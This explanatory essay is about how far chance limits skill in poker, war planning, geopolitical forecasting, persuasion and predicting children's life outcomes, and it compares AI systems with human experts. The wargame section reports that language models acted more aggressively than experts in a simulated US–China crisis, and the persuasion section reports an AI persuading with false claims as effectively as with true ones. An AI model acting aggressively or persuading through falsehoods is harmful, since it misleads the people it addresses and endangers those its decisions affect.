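With w = 5 and s = 100, a player with £2,000 at a table with a £2 big blind has 1,000 big blinds and a 37% chance of going broke. Moving to a £1 big blind cuts the risk to 14%, and moving to 50p cuts it to 2%, but average winnings per hand fall in proportion to the big blind. Kelly's rule settles the same trade-off for someone betting on a biased coin.

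Stakes can also be too low to cover the cost of computing. Provost and colleagues spent $1,915 on computing for GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands, or about 38 cents a hand. A player with an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands earns 0.05 big blinds a hand, so at that cost the player would profit only if the big blind were more than about $7.70.

In the earlier example, the weaker player finishes ahead 44% of the time after 1,000 hands but only 6% of the time after 100,000, so the weaker player should want a short match and the stronger one a long match. Programs have an advantage apart from skill because they can play many tables at once without tiring. A program playing 40 online tables at 200 hands an hour each would finish 160,000 hands in 20 hours. Online poker sites generally ban such programs.

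## Chance in war

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who fought against Napoleon, wrote in *On War* that, of all human activities, war most resembles a game of cards. But a poker player can play 100,000 hands under fixed rules, enough for skill to show in the results. A country fights few wars, its enemy may change the rules, and one defeat can be final. Many soldiers and scholars conclude that war is too uncertain for superior planning to guarantee victory.

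Hardly anyone would dispute the claim as it stands, because a guarantee is a very high standard. How much the odds improve with better planning matters more, and that depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

### Friction, interaction and chance

The historian Alan Beyerchen, in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992), finds three sources of unpredictability in *On War*. The first is interaction. An enemy, unlike a mason's stone, reacts to every move, so neither side can work out a campaign in advance. Clausewitz compared the two sides to wrestlers, whose bodies end up in positions that neither could hold alone.

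The second source is friction, Clausewitz's word for everything that separates real war from war on paper. "Everything in war is simple, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. Even the least important individual in an army can cause a delay, and orders and reports get garbled as they pass through the ranks. If a plan needs 50 units to arrive on time, and each has an independent 99% chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is only about 60%.

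Planners can do a lot about friction. Clausewitz thought that training, discipline and a determined commander could counteract it but not remove it. Raising each unit's reliability to 99.9% gives the plan a 95% chance of success. Even at the original reliability, a plan that still works with up to two units late succeeds about 99% of the time, and planners don't need to predict which units will be late.

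The third source is chance, which Beyerchen explains using the ideas of the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Some chance comes from many small causes, and statistics can deal with it. Some comes from a tiny cause that grows into a large effect, as in a chaotic system. The rest comes from studying parts of the world separately when they affect one another.

Beyerchen mainly argues that Clausewitz understood war as nonlinear. In a linear system, effects are proportional to their causes and the whole is the sum of its parts. War has neither property, because a minor incident can decide a battle and each side's actions can be understood only as responses to the other's. Clausewitz wrote that a theory of war should be like an object suspended between three magnets: popular passion, chance and government policy. A pendulum swinging above three real magnets follows a path that nobody can repeat exactly.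 Beyerchen claims only that Clausewitz saw why exact prediction would fail, not that he anticipated chaos theory. *War Is the Storm* (2022), from the US Naval War College Review, goes further and puts complexity at the core of Clausewitz's theory.

Beyerchen's reading of Clausewitz's *On War* is persuasive, but it doesn't measure how unpredictable war is. He doesn't estimate how fast small errors grow in a campaign, so he gives no limit on how far ahead its course could be predicted. He also accepts that an observer can anticipate the overall kind of pattern, if not the details. Clausewitz himself thought intellect mattered in war, and he quoted with approval Napoleon's remark that many of a commander's decisions resemble mathematical problems worthy of Newton or Euler.

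### Why nobody can tell which crises will become wars

A different argument assumes that leaders are rational. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement ends it. The political scientist James Fearon argued that they fail to do so mainly because each side is unsure how much the other would endure, and each has a reason to bluff.

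Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, drew a further conclusion:

1. A rational state uses everything it knows about its opponent when it decides what to demand.
2. What it knows therefore changes the terms of the settlement and can't explain why bargaining fails.
3. Bargaining fails only when the state misjudges how little the opponent would accept.
4. A rational state doesn't misjudge in a consistent direction, so its errors are random from its own point of view.
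5. Among crises where both sides are willing to fight, nobody can therefore say in advance which will become wars.

Gartzke compares such a state to an archer who allows for wind and distance but still misses by a different amount with each shot.

In Gartzke's example, countries A and B dispute $100, and each has a 50% chance of winning it in a war. War would cost A $20. B's cost is somewhere between zero and an upper limit C, with every value equally likely, and only B knows it. A makes one demand, and B either accepts or fights. Gartzke calculated that war would follow half the time. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke, 2003) corrected the chance of war to ½ − 10/C, because A also has to allow for its own losses if B refuses. If C is $50, A demands $65 and war follows 30% of the time.

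Extending the example shows what better information would be worth to A:

| What A knows about B's cost of war | A's best demand | Chance of war | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is between $0 and $50 | $65 | 30% | $54.50 |
| Whether it is above or below $25 | $75 if above, $52.50 if below | 5% | About $62.60 |
| The exact figure | $50 plus B's cost | 0% | $75 |

The uncertainty in this model comes from missing information. Learning the answer to one yes-or-no question about B would remove most of the risk of war, and a good enough intelligence service would remove all of it, but B is trying to hide the answer. Gartzke accepts that someone with access to the states' private information might be able to predict wars, and that existing theories already do well at identifying countries that won't fight each other. His argument concerns only whether a war starts, so it puts no limit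 on how well a planner could fight one.

### Chaos in a simulated battle

The closest thing to a demonstration of chaos in combat comes from a computer. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, studied a very simple simulated battle at RAND, a research organisation that advises the American military. Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing Non-Monotonicities in Combat Models*, lists its rules, which contain no randomness:

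- Losses. At each step Red loses one soldier for every 512 Blue soldiers, and Blue loses one for every 2,048 Red soldiers. If these were the only rules, the sides would be evenly matched when Red had twice as many troops.
- Reinforcements. Blue calls for 300 more troops when Red outnumbers it by at least four to one, or when Blue falls below 80% of its starting strength. Red does so when its advantage drops to 2.5 to one, or when it falls below 80%. Troops arrive 70 steps after the call, and each side can call for them up to five times.
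- Withdrawal. Blue gives up when Red outnumbers it by ten to one, and Red when its advantage drops to 1.5 to one. Either side also gives up if it falls below 70% of its starting strength.

When Blue starts with 900 troops, Red starts to win at about 2,800 troops and wins with any larger number, as expected. When Blue starts with 450, the winner switches back and forth many times as Red's starting force increases from 700 to 1,800. Dewar and his colleagues call such results non-monotonic, meaning that adding strength to one side can make its outcome worse.

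Extra troops can hurt Red by making Blue call in its reserves earlier. When 450 Blue troops face 1,700 Red troops, Blue first calls for reinforcements after about 40 steps, when Red outnumbers it four to one. If Red has 1,800 troops, it outnumbers Blue four to one at the start, so Blue calls at once and its 300 reinforcements arrive about 40 steps sooner. A change in timing like this can decide which side reaches its withdrawal threshold first.

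Dewar and colleagues found that non-monotonic results could be widespread, and traced them to mathematical chaos. Vinyard later varied the model's settings and mapped the winner, or a related measure, for 144 combinations; 78 of the maps had non-monotonic regions. He also reports that analysts had found similar behaviour in Vector-in-Command, a much larger simulation that the US Army used.

This doesn't prove that real battles are chaotic, and the RAND researchers warned that the model's chaos might not reflect the battlefield. Much of that chaos comes from rigid thresholds for withdrawal. A real commander doesn't retreat because his force has fallen from 70.1% to 69.9% of its original strength. Vinyard recounts that an analyst named Cooper made one small change, so that each side counted its reserves as well as its engaged troops before withdrawing. This more sensible rule removed the erratic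 results in the part of the model he examined, which better forecasting could not have done.

Adding randomness to a combat model can also make its results less irregular. Vinyard made some of the fixed numbers vary slightly, ran each battle 1,000 times and recorded how often Red won. Varying the loss rates reduced the irregularity about 10,000-fold on average, and left a band of uncertain outcomes between regions where one side nearly always won. Varying some other combinations of numbers made the irregularity about 100 times worse. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, likewise found that results depend on where an analyst adds randomness and how much.

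### How well people predict winners and lengths

Planners have little reason to trust larger simulations either. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, says no combat model has been shown to replicate real battles, partly because nobody has systematically collected the data such models need. It compared battles from 1600 to 1900 with those from 1904 to 1991 and found little support for the reasoning behind the RAND model's loss rule. *The Base of Sand Problem*, by RAND analysts Davis and Blumenthal, called the US Defense Department's whole approach to developing and using combat models fatally flawed.

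The political scientist Stephen Biddle compared the usual measures of national strength, such as population and military spending, with the results of past wars, and found that they predicted the winner little better than a coin toss. He argues that how an army uses its forces matters more, so skill can still affect the outcome.

Experts have greatly overestimated some defenders and underestimated others. Before the 1991 Gulf War, many predicted thousands or tens of thousands of American casualties, but about 600 Americans were killed or wounded in action. In August 2021 American officials thought Kabul might hold out for one to three months, but the Taliban took it within days. In February 2022 many expected Kyiv to fall within days of a Russian invasion, but Ukraine held the city and the war lasted for years. These are famous mistakes, so they can't show how often experts are right.

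Even a fair sample of wars would make strength look less important than it is. If Gartzke and Fearon are right, a weak country that knows it would lose usually gives way before a war starts. So the wars that happen are more often those in which the two sides disagreed about who would win, and these are the hardest to predict.

### One decisive battle or a long series

The structure of a conflict also affects how much skill counts. Suppose the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning each engagement, and whoever wins most engagements wins the war.

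| Form of the contest | Stronger side wins | Weaker side wins |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive battle | 60% | 40% |
| Best of 7 | 71% | 29% |
| Best of 25 | 85% | 15% |

As in poker, a longer contest favours the stronger side, though it fights no better in the last row than in the first.

The calculation assumes that winning one engagement doesn't change the odds in the next, but in real wars it does. Beyerchen notes that Clausewitz saw how one defeat leads to further losses. As a beaten army retreats, it loses weapons and its soldiers desert, which lowers morale and causes more losses. Suppose that whoever wins the first battle then has an 80% chance in every later one. The winner of the first battle would almost always win the war, so the stronger side would win about 60% of the time in both a best-of-7 and a best-of-25 contest.

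Engagements can also share a hidden cause, and fighting more of them doesn't average out its effect. Suppose a new weapon is equally likely to work well against this enemy, giving its owner an 80% chance of winning each battle, or to work poorly, giving a 40% chance. The average chance is still 60%, but the owner wins a best-of-25 war only 58% of the time.

Victory can also work against the winner. Clausewitz thought that a defeat might rouse the losing side, and wars aren't simply decided by who wins the most battles. Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC and was arguably the best general of his time. Rome refused to negotiate, raised new legions, avoided pitched battles with him for years and won the war.

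### What a capable side can do about uncertainty

Rome's response shows that a side can win a war even if it cannot predict the battles, provided it can survive losing them. A good planner can reduce the need for prediction in several other ways.

One way to reduce the role of chance is to choose when to fight. Suppose that half of a side's opportunities offer an 80% chance of success and half offer 40%. If it has to take them all, it wins 60% of its battles and 71% of best-of-7 contests. If it can recognise the good opportunities and decline the rest, it wins 97% of best-of-7 contests. But the enemy will also be trying to choose its battles, so battles that both sides accept happen mainly when one side has misjudged the odds. A planner with better information makes fewer of these mistakes.

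A general who keeps troops in reserve doesn't need to predict where the enemy will attack, but does need to respond quickly. For example, a general with 100 troops might have to guard two passes and need 60 troops to hold whichever one the enemy attacks. With 50 at each pass, the defence always fails. With 60 at one and 40 at the other, it fails half the time if the enemy picks a pass at random. With 40 at each and 20 in reserve between them, it succeeds if the reserve reaches the attacked pass in time.

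The best result may be to get what one wants without a war. In Gartzke's example where the costs of fighting are known, if each side would lose $20 by fighting, both prefer any division that gives each of them between $30 and $70 to war. A side that can prove it is stronger can hold out for more. In this case superior planning leads to better terms in an agreement, and chance in battle plays little part.

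### Gambling by the weaker side

Like the weaker player in poker, the weaker side in a war does better in a short contest, so it should try to force a single decisive battle. It may even prefer a plan that is worse on average but less predictable. Suppose an ordinary plan leaves it one unit behind on average, with a standard deviation of one unit, and it needs to finish ahead. If results follow a bell curve, it succeeds 16% of the time. A reckless plan that leaves it 1.5 units behind on average, with a standard deviation of three, succeeds 31% of the time.

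A side that expects to lose a long war may prefer a gamble, even a poor one, to a slower defeat. Before the Second World War, Japan's navy planned for one decisive fleet battle, partly because Japan could not match American industry in a long war. In December 1944, Hitler sent much of Germany's remaining reserve through the Ardennes towards Antwerp, although his generals thought the target was out of reach and proposed a smaller attack. The offensive failed and left Germany with fewer troops to defend itself.

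The stronger side can often avoid the gamble by dispersing its forces and holding back a reserve, as long as no single blow can destroy it. Nuclear weapons make that condition very hard to meet. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a country can also gain from a "threat that leaves something to chance", by starting a crisis that neither side fully controls. Even an opponent that is better at planning battles must then give way or accept some risk of catastrophe. A country can also randomise its smaller decisions, such as patrol times, so that a better planner has no pattern to find, as with equilibrium play in poker.

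### Language models in wargames

Tests of AI in wargames have mostly shown weak planning, with performance well below any limit set by chance. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested an agent built on a language model against two demonstration opponents, red and blue. Its average win rate against the two ranged from 5% to 65% across the reported scenarios. In one scenario it never beat the red opponent and always beat the blue one, so the starting position may have mattered more than the agent's planning.

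Language models also judge opponents poorly. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises a 2024 comparison of language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was worded, and they did not meaningfully account for differences between opponents. The last fault is serious because war, as Clausewitz defined it, is an interaction between opponents.

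*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports better results for a model trained on military doctrine, whose planning a panel of 47 senior strategists rated 8.4 out of 10. But a panel can judge only whether a plan looks good. *Not Yet* (2026) tested plans against opponents in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields without seeing how their rivals have divided theirs. Humans beat the language models, even when there were equal numbers of human and model strategies. The best human entries built five strong positions and kept some forces on four weaker ones. The models' plans were often plausible, but they relied too much on obvious number patterns and were poorly matched to what the other players did.

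## Forecasting political events and individual lives

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think forecasts of these events have a high irreducible error and that trained people are already close to that limit. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

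### What would refute the prediction

An AI would refute the forecasting half of the essay's claim if it consistently beat trained people by a clear margin on new political questions. This is a high bar, because the essay refers particularly to teams of people with simple automated tools. Khoja proposed an easier test in *AI and Its Consequences*. An AI would pass by beating expert forecasters who work without AI, or by outscoring well-regarded forecasting platforms on a representative set of questions. Khoja put the chance of an AI passing by the end of November 2026 at 60%.

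The prediction could hardly fail if the human team may consult the best AI forecaster, because the team could copy the AI's answers and never fall far behind. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

People disagree about how much the result would tell us. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the prediction a great test case. If AI stops improving at about the level of the best people, he would take more seriously the idea that it will also do so in persuasion and research. Daniel Reeves, who has studied prediction markets, thinks forecasting is the exception. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares it to Candy Land, a children's board game with no skill in it. He expects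 AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting but far better at most other things.

### How good trained people are

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives a government an 80% chance of losing an election scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it loses and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it wins. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

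If the government's chance of losing really is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% will score 0.16 on average (0.8 × 0.04 plus 0.2 × 0.64), which is the irreducible error for that question. Exaggerating to 90% would worsen the average to 0.17.

The best-known baselines for human forecasting come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which covers tens of thousands of forecasts that 284 experts made over about two decades. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Their accuracy fell as they looked further ahead, and Tetlock later wrote that it approached chance at about five years.

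Between 2011 and 2015 Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. Each year they named the best 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the first group scored 0.25 in the year they were selected, against 0.37 for everyone else. Those figures use an older version of the Brier score that is twice as large, so they correspond to about 0.125 and 0.185 on the scale used here.

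Some of that gap must have been luck, since the project chose the superforecasters for their scores that year. But the gap grew in later years, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If their scores had been pure luck, nearly all of them would have fallen back to the average.

Superforecasters could also distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a chaotic system, forecasting five times as far ahead would require vastly more precise measurements. Superforecasters managed it mostly with public information and better habits of thought, so ordinary forecasters had been well short of the limit of what could be predicted.

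There is less evidence about longer horizons. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### AI forecasters reach the human level

FRI also runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. Software generates half of the 500 questions in each round from sources such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or estimate their likelihood. *ForecastBench* (2024) reported that the best language models did worse than superforecasters when the test began.

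In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p-values from 0.14 to 0.41). The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with software that searches for current news. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. FRI warned that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, but a small sample can hide a real difference in either direction.

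The forecasting site Metaculus gives people a better chance by comparing teams. In four quarterly contests, a team of its professional forecasters answered the same questions as a team of the best AI systems. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. The final column converts this score into an example.

| Quarter | AI team's score against the professionals | 95% interval | AI team's probability if the professionals said 60% |
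|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 49% |

These figures come from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own tests and other research. They contradict any claim of parity in mid-2025, but the newest is more than a year old. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

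An AI then won the summer Metaculus Cup, which ended in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of people and programs had entered. The site's forecasters had given AI a 15% chance of winning that summer. The questions included whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been aboard a certain ship, and what Brent crude oil would cost. The winner's developer said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

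Winning one cup is weak evidence of superiority. The contest has about 50 questions, a four-month horizon and entrants who are not necessarily the world's best. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The worse forecaster will still get the better score over 50 questions about 22% of the time, and making the difference clear would take more than 300 questions. With hundreds of entrants, the winner will usually be both skilled and lucky. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls these contests "exhibition results". But he thinks AI is now close to skilled people, which he did not think a year earlier.

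### Easy questions, copied prices and leaked answers

Forecasters can score well because the questions are easy. In ForecastBench's market half, the forecaster sees the market's price, which is itself a good forecast. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compared 527 sets of forecasts with those prices and found that 442 scored significantly worse than simply repeating the price would have. Half of the questions were already nearly settled, with market prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

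Dominus also compared ForecastBench's own simple models with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters plausibly improved on the price, and neither result would remain statistically significant after correcting for the 527 tests run.

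The human data in this comparison are also limited. ForecastBench's baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who each forecast once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had been settled by August 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update as they go. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project, sells superforecasts and so has a financial interest in the result. But teams in the original project were about 23% more accurate than individuals, which supports the objection. On the other hand, the baseline is the median of all 39 forecasts, which cancels out many individual mistakes.

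Few of the questions resemble the ones governments worry about. Good Judgment objects that a sports database is enough to answer a market question on whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one AI system, criticizes ForecastBench for asking about chess players' ratings and Metaculus's AI contest for asking about podcast rankings. The settled questions also tend to have the shortest horizons, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

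Testing an AI on events that have already happened can leak the answers, even if researchers tell it to ignore anything it learned later. The model may know the result from its training, and a search engine may return articles written afterwards. The AIA Forecaster system scored 0.108 on old ForecastBench questions against 0.111 for superforecasters, but its developers found such leaks in 1.65% of search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* therefore does not accept such results as proof that AI matches superforecasters. ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests avoid leaks by using only events that haven't yet happened.

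The best AI systems now seem to be about as accurate as strong human forecasters working alone on short questions, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Nobody has reported a recent contest between AI and a new, well-supported human team on geopolitical questions. FRI planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

Equally accurate forecasters can earn very different amounts. A human superforecast can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for a forecast and takes ten minutes. One of Preseen's developers reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Scott Alexander attributes such gains partly to speed, since a program can check hundreds of markets a week for mistaken prices. The developer told him that the easy profits were gone and that rivals with similar programs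 were competing for the rest.

### Persuasion and the one-pound donation

A larger and more careful study tested a claim slightly different from the persuasion half of the prediction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

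| Persuader | Shift in attitude compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human typing speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

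The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics and could win cash prizes. No one in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average. The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294-word messages almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Slowing the AI down cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and removed its lead over the coached debaters. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones.

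This result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed matters only in a few special tasks. It also rules out the idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion by text. People in this experiment were limited by how quickly they could type and recall facts. The experiment did not allow copying and pasting, so a team with prepared answers might do better than one debater.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

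In a final study, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3p more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6p more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

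The donations involve real behaviour, but they don't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed an earlier experiment of this kind, in which people gave up a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people often give to charity voluntarily. Someone who gives 21p to help children may well be glad they did. Hackenburg and colleagues also call the donation low-stakes.

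A proper test would need people to do something they would clearly regret, such as handing over their savings or a work password, and no ethics committee would allow that. Researchers could instead stage harmless versions, such as a request for a password that protects nothing, and compare AI with experienced human fraudsters or security testers. Until they do, the prediction about self-interest remains untested, though the reason given for it, that people are near the limit, looks weaker than it did in 2025.

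### Why scores don't reveal the limit

A forecaster's record can set an upper limit on irreducible error, but it can't show how much lower that error might be. Suppose someone says 70% for each of 100 events and 70 of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. The record would look the same whether each event really had a 70% chance, so that nobody could have done better, or somebody with the right information could have identified the 70 events in advance and scored zero.

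Researchers can test how random a coin toss is by repeating it, but nobody can rerun an election from the same starting point, so arguments about the role of chance in elections are indirect. Reeves relies on a study he co-authored in 2010, which found that prediction markets for American football and film revenues were only 3% to 6% more accurate than simple statistical models. He infers that most of what these methods fail to predict is chance, and that predicting most things is about as hard as predicting next month's weather.

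Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately keep matches close, for example with salary caps. In the sports data, the best forecasts beat always guessing 50% by only 0.04 in Brier score, while the professionals on Metaculus's questions, which are mostly about geopolitics, beat it by 0.13. The limit on forecasting sport therefore can't also apply to politics.

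He then tries to estimate what the best possible AI might add, using a scale on which professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight about 100. If AI gained as much over the best people as markets gained over simple models in Reeves's study, it would reach 56. A gain as large as the best known team's over ordinary professionals would take it to 65, and a comparison with chess programs gives 85. If the market price for an event were 50% and the event later happened, forecasters at those three levels would on average have said 54%, 56% and 62%.

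As he says, these figures are guesses. They don't measure the limit itself, because each assumes that the gain in one field resembles the gain in another. They do show how modest a large gain in skill could look, since even his most capable forecaster would be quite unsure about such an event.

Two facts suggest that people have not yet reached the limit. Superforecasters have done much better than the experts whose poor record Tetlock reported in 2005, although on questions with shorter horizons. Forecasters, both human and AI, have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. If several such errors share a cause, a better forecaster could correct it. But because AI's successes tend to come together,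 the errors could also be a single piece of bad luck.

FRI researchers are rerunning simulated histories in Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game and play it forward many times. If war breaks out in 700 of 1,000 replays, no forecaster who sees only the saved position can average a Brier score better than 0.21. This measures irreducible error directly, but only for the game.

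### The Fragile Families Challenge

The most thorough attempt to find how well individual lives can be predicted used the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed children born in large American cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers collected information at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Before releasing the results for age 15, Matthew Salganik and colleagues held a contest to predict them, which they described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

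1. They gave researchers 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected up to age 9.
2. For half of the families, they also gave six results from age 15. These were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training.
3. Teams built models from that half and predicted the results for the others.
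4. The organisers scored the final predictions on families whose results no team had seen.

The score was R², the share of squared error that a model removes compared with predicting the average for everyone. A perfect model scores 1, and predicting the average scores about 0.

The best predictions from 160 teams had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than from predicting the average for everyone, and 0.05 means it is less than 3% smaller. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the same outcome or a closely related one at age 9.

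The teams also failed on the same families. Their predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and the size of an error depended much more on the family than on the method. Narayanan and Kapoor use the contest in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) to argue that predicting people's futures is hard for reasons that better algorithms won't remove.

Salganik and several others later investigated the reasons. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported long interviews with 40 of the families. They divide prediction error into two parts:

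squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error, which no method could remove using this survey alone, has several sources. Some events, such as a death in the family, happen after the last interview. Surveys omit some things that matter, such as a neighbour who helps with homework, and record others badly. Learning error arises because researchers have only a limited number of families from which to learn how the survey answers relate to the outcomes. The teams had about six times as many variables as families, which left them too little data to find complicated patterns.

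Suppose that ten independent and equally important causes determine a child's grades, and a survey records two of them perfectly. No prediction from the survey can then have an R² above 0.2, whether 160 teams try or a million. If half the variation in the survey's measurements of those two causes is noise, the limit falls to 0.1. But someone who could observe all ten causes would predict the grades exactly.

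The 160 teams all had the same information, the same sample and the same six-year gap between the last interview and the result. Their shared failure is therefore good evidence of the survey's limits, but only weak evidence about how predictable children's lives are. A teacher who had seen a fourteen-year-old's latest report would probably have predicted her grades better than any of the teams. An AI that could read school records and talk to the families every month might do better still, although it could not foresee a car accident and few families would want such close monitoring.

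More data has helped with some predictions. In 2023, researchers trained a model called life2vec on records of about six million people in Denmark, and it predicted early deaths better than existing methods. Medical records contain direct warning signs of death, so evictions or grades may not be as easy to predict.

Researchers could estimate the limit on how accurately the survey data can predict children's results by finding families with identical records and measuring how much their children's results differ. But even 20 yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations of answers, and among 4,242 families with thousands of answers each, no two match. Researchers therefore have to decide which differences to ignore, and for that they need a theory of which differences affect the results.

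### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about people can change what they do. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast, but a published forecast makes her supporters complacent, so that announcing a probability f lowers her chance to 0.8 − 0.3f. Announcing 80% would cut her real chance to 56%. The only accurate announcement is about 62%, where f = 0.8 − 0.3f. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever people's response changes continuously with the forecast.

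There may be no accurate public forecast of an event if the response to the forecast changes abruptly at some threshold. Suppose that a riot has a 90% chance of happening, but the government will send police if a published forecast reaches 50%, which would reduce the chance to 10%. Any published forecast of 50% or more makes the true chance 10%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 90%, so no published figure can be accurate. A superintelligence would face the same problem, though it could keep its forecast private or publish two conditional ones, 90% without police and 10% with them.

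Anyone choosing between policies needs conditional forecasts. AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when FRI tested them about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because only one of the conditions comes true.

AI forecasts already affect some of the things they predict. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that customers use its forecasts when they trade. If enough traders follow the same forecast, prices will move towards it, and the forecast may look accurate for that reason alone.

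Other forecasters can influence the events they predict. A prime minister who can choose the date of an election can predict that date better than any outside expert. Alexander mentions bettors who threatened journalists into covering up information that would have made the bettors lose. A campaign with a very persuasive AI might make its preferred result more likely, even if it could predict the result no better than its rivals. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effects fade, which suggests that the campaign would have to reach voters often or shortly before the vote.

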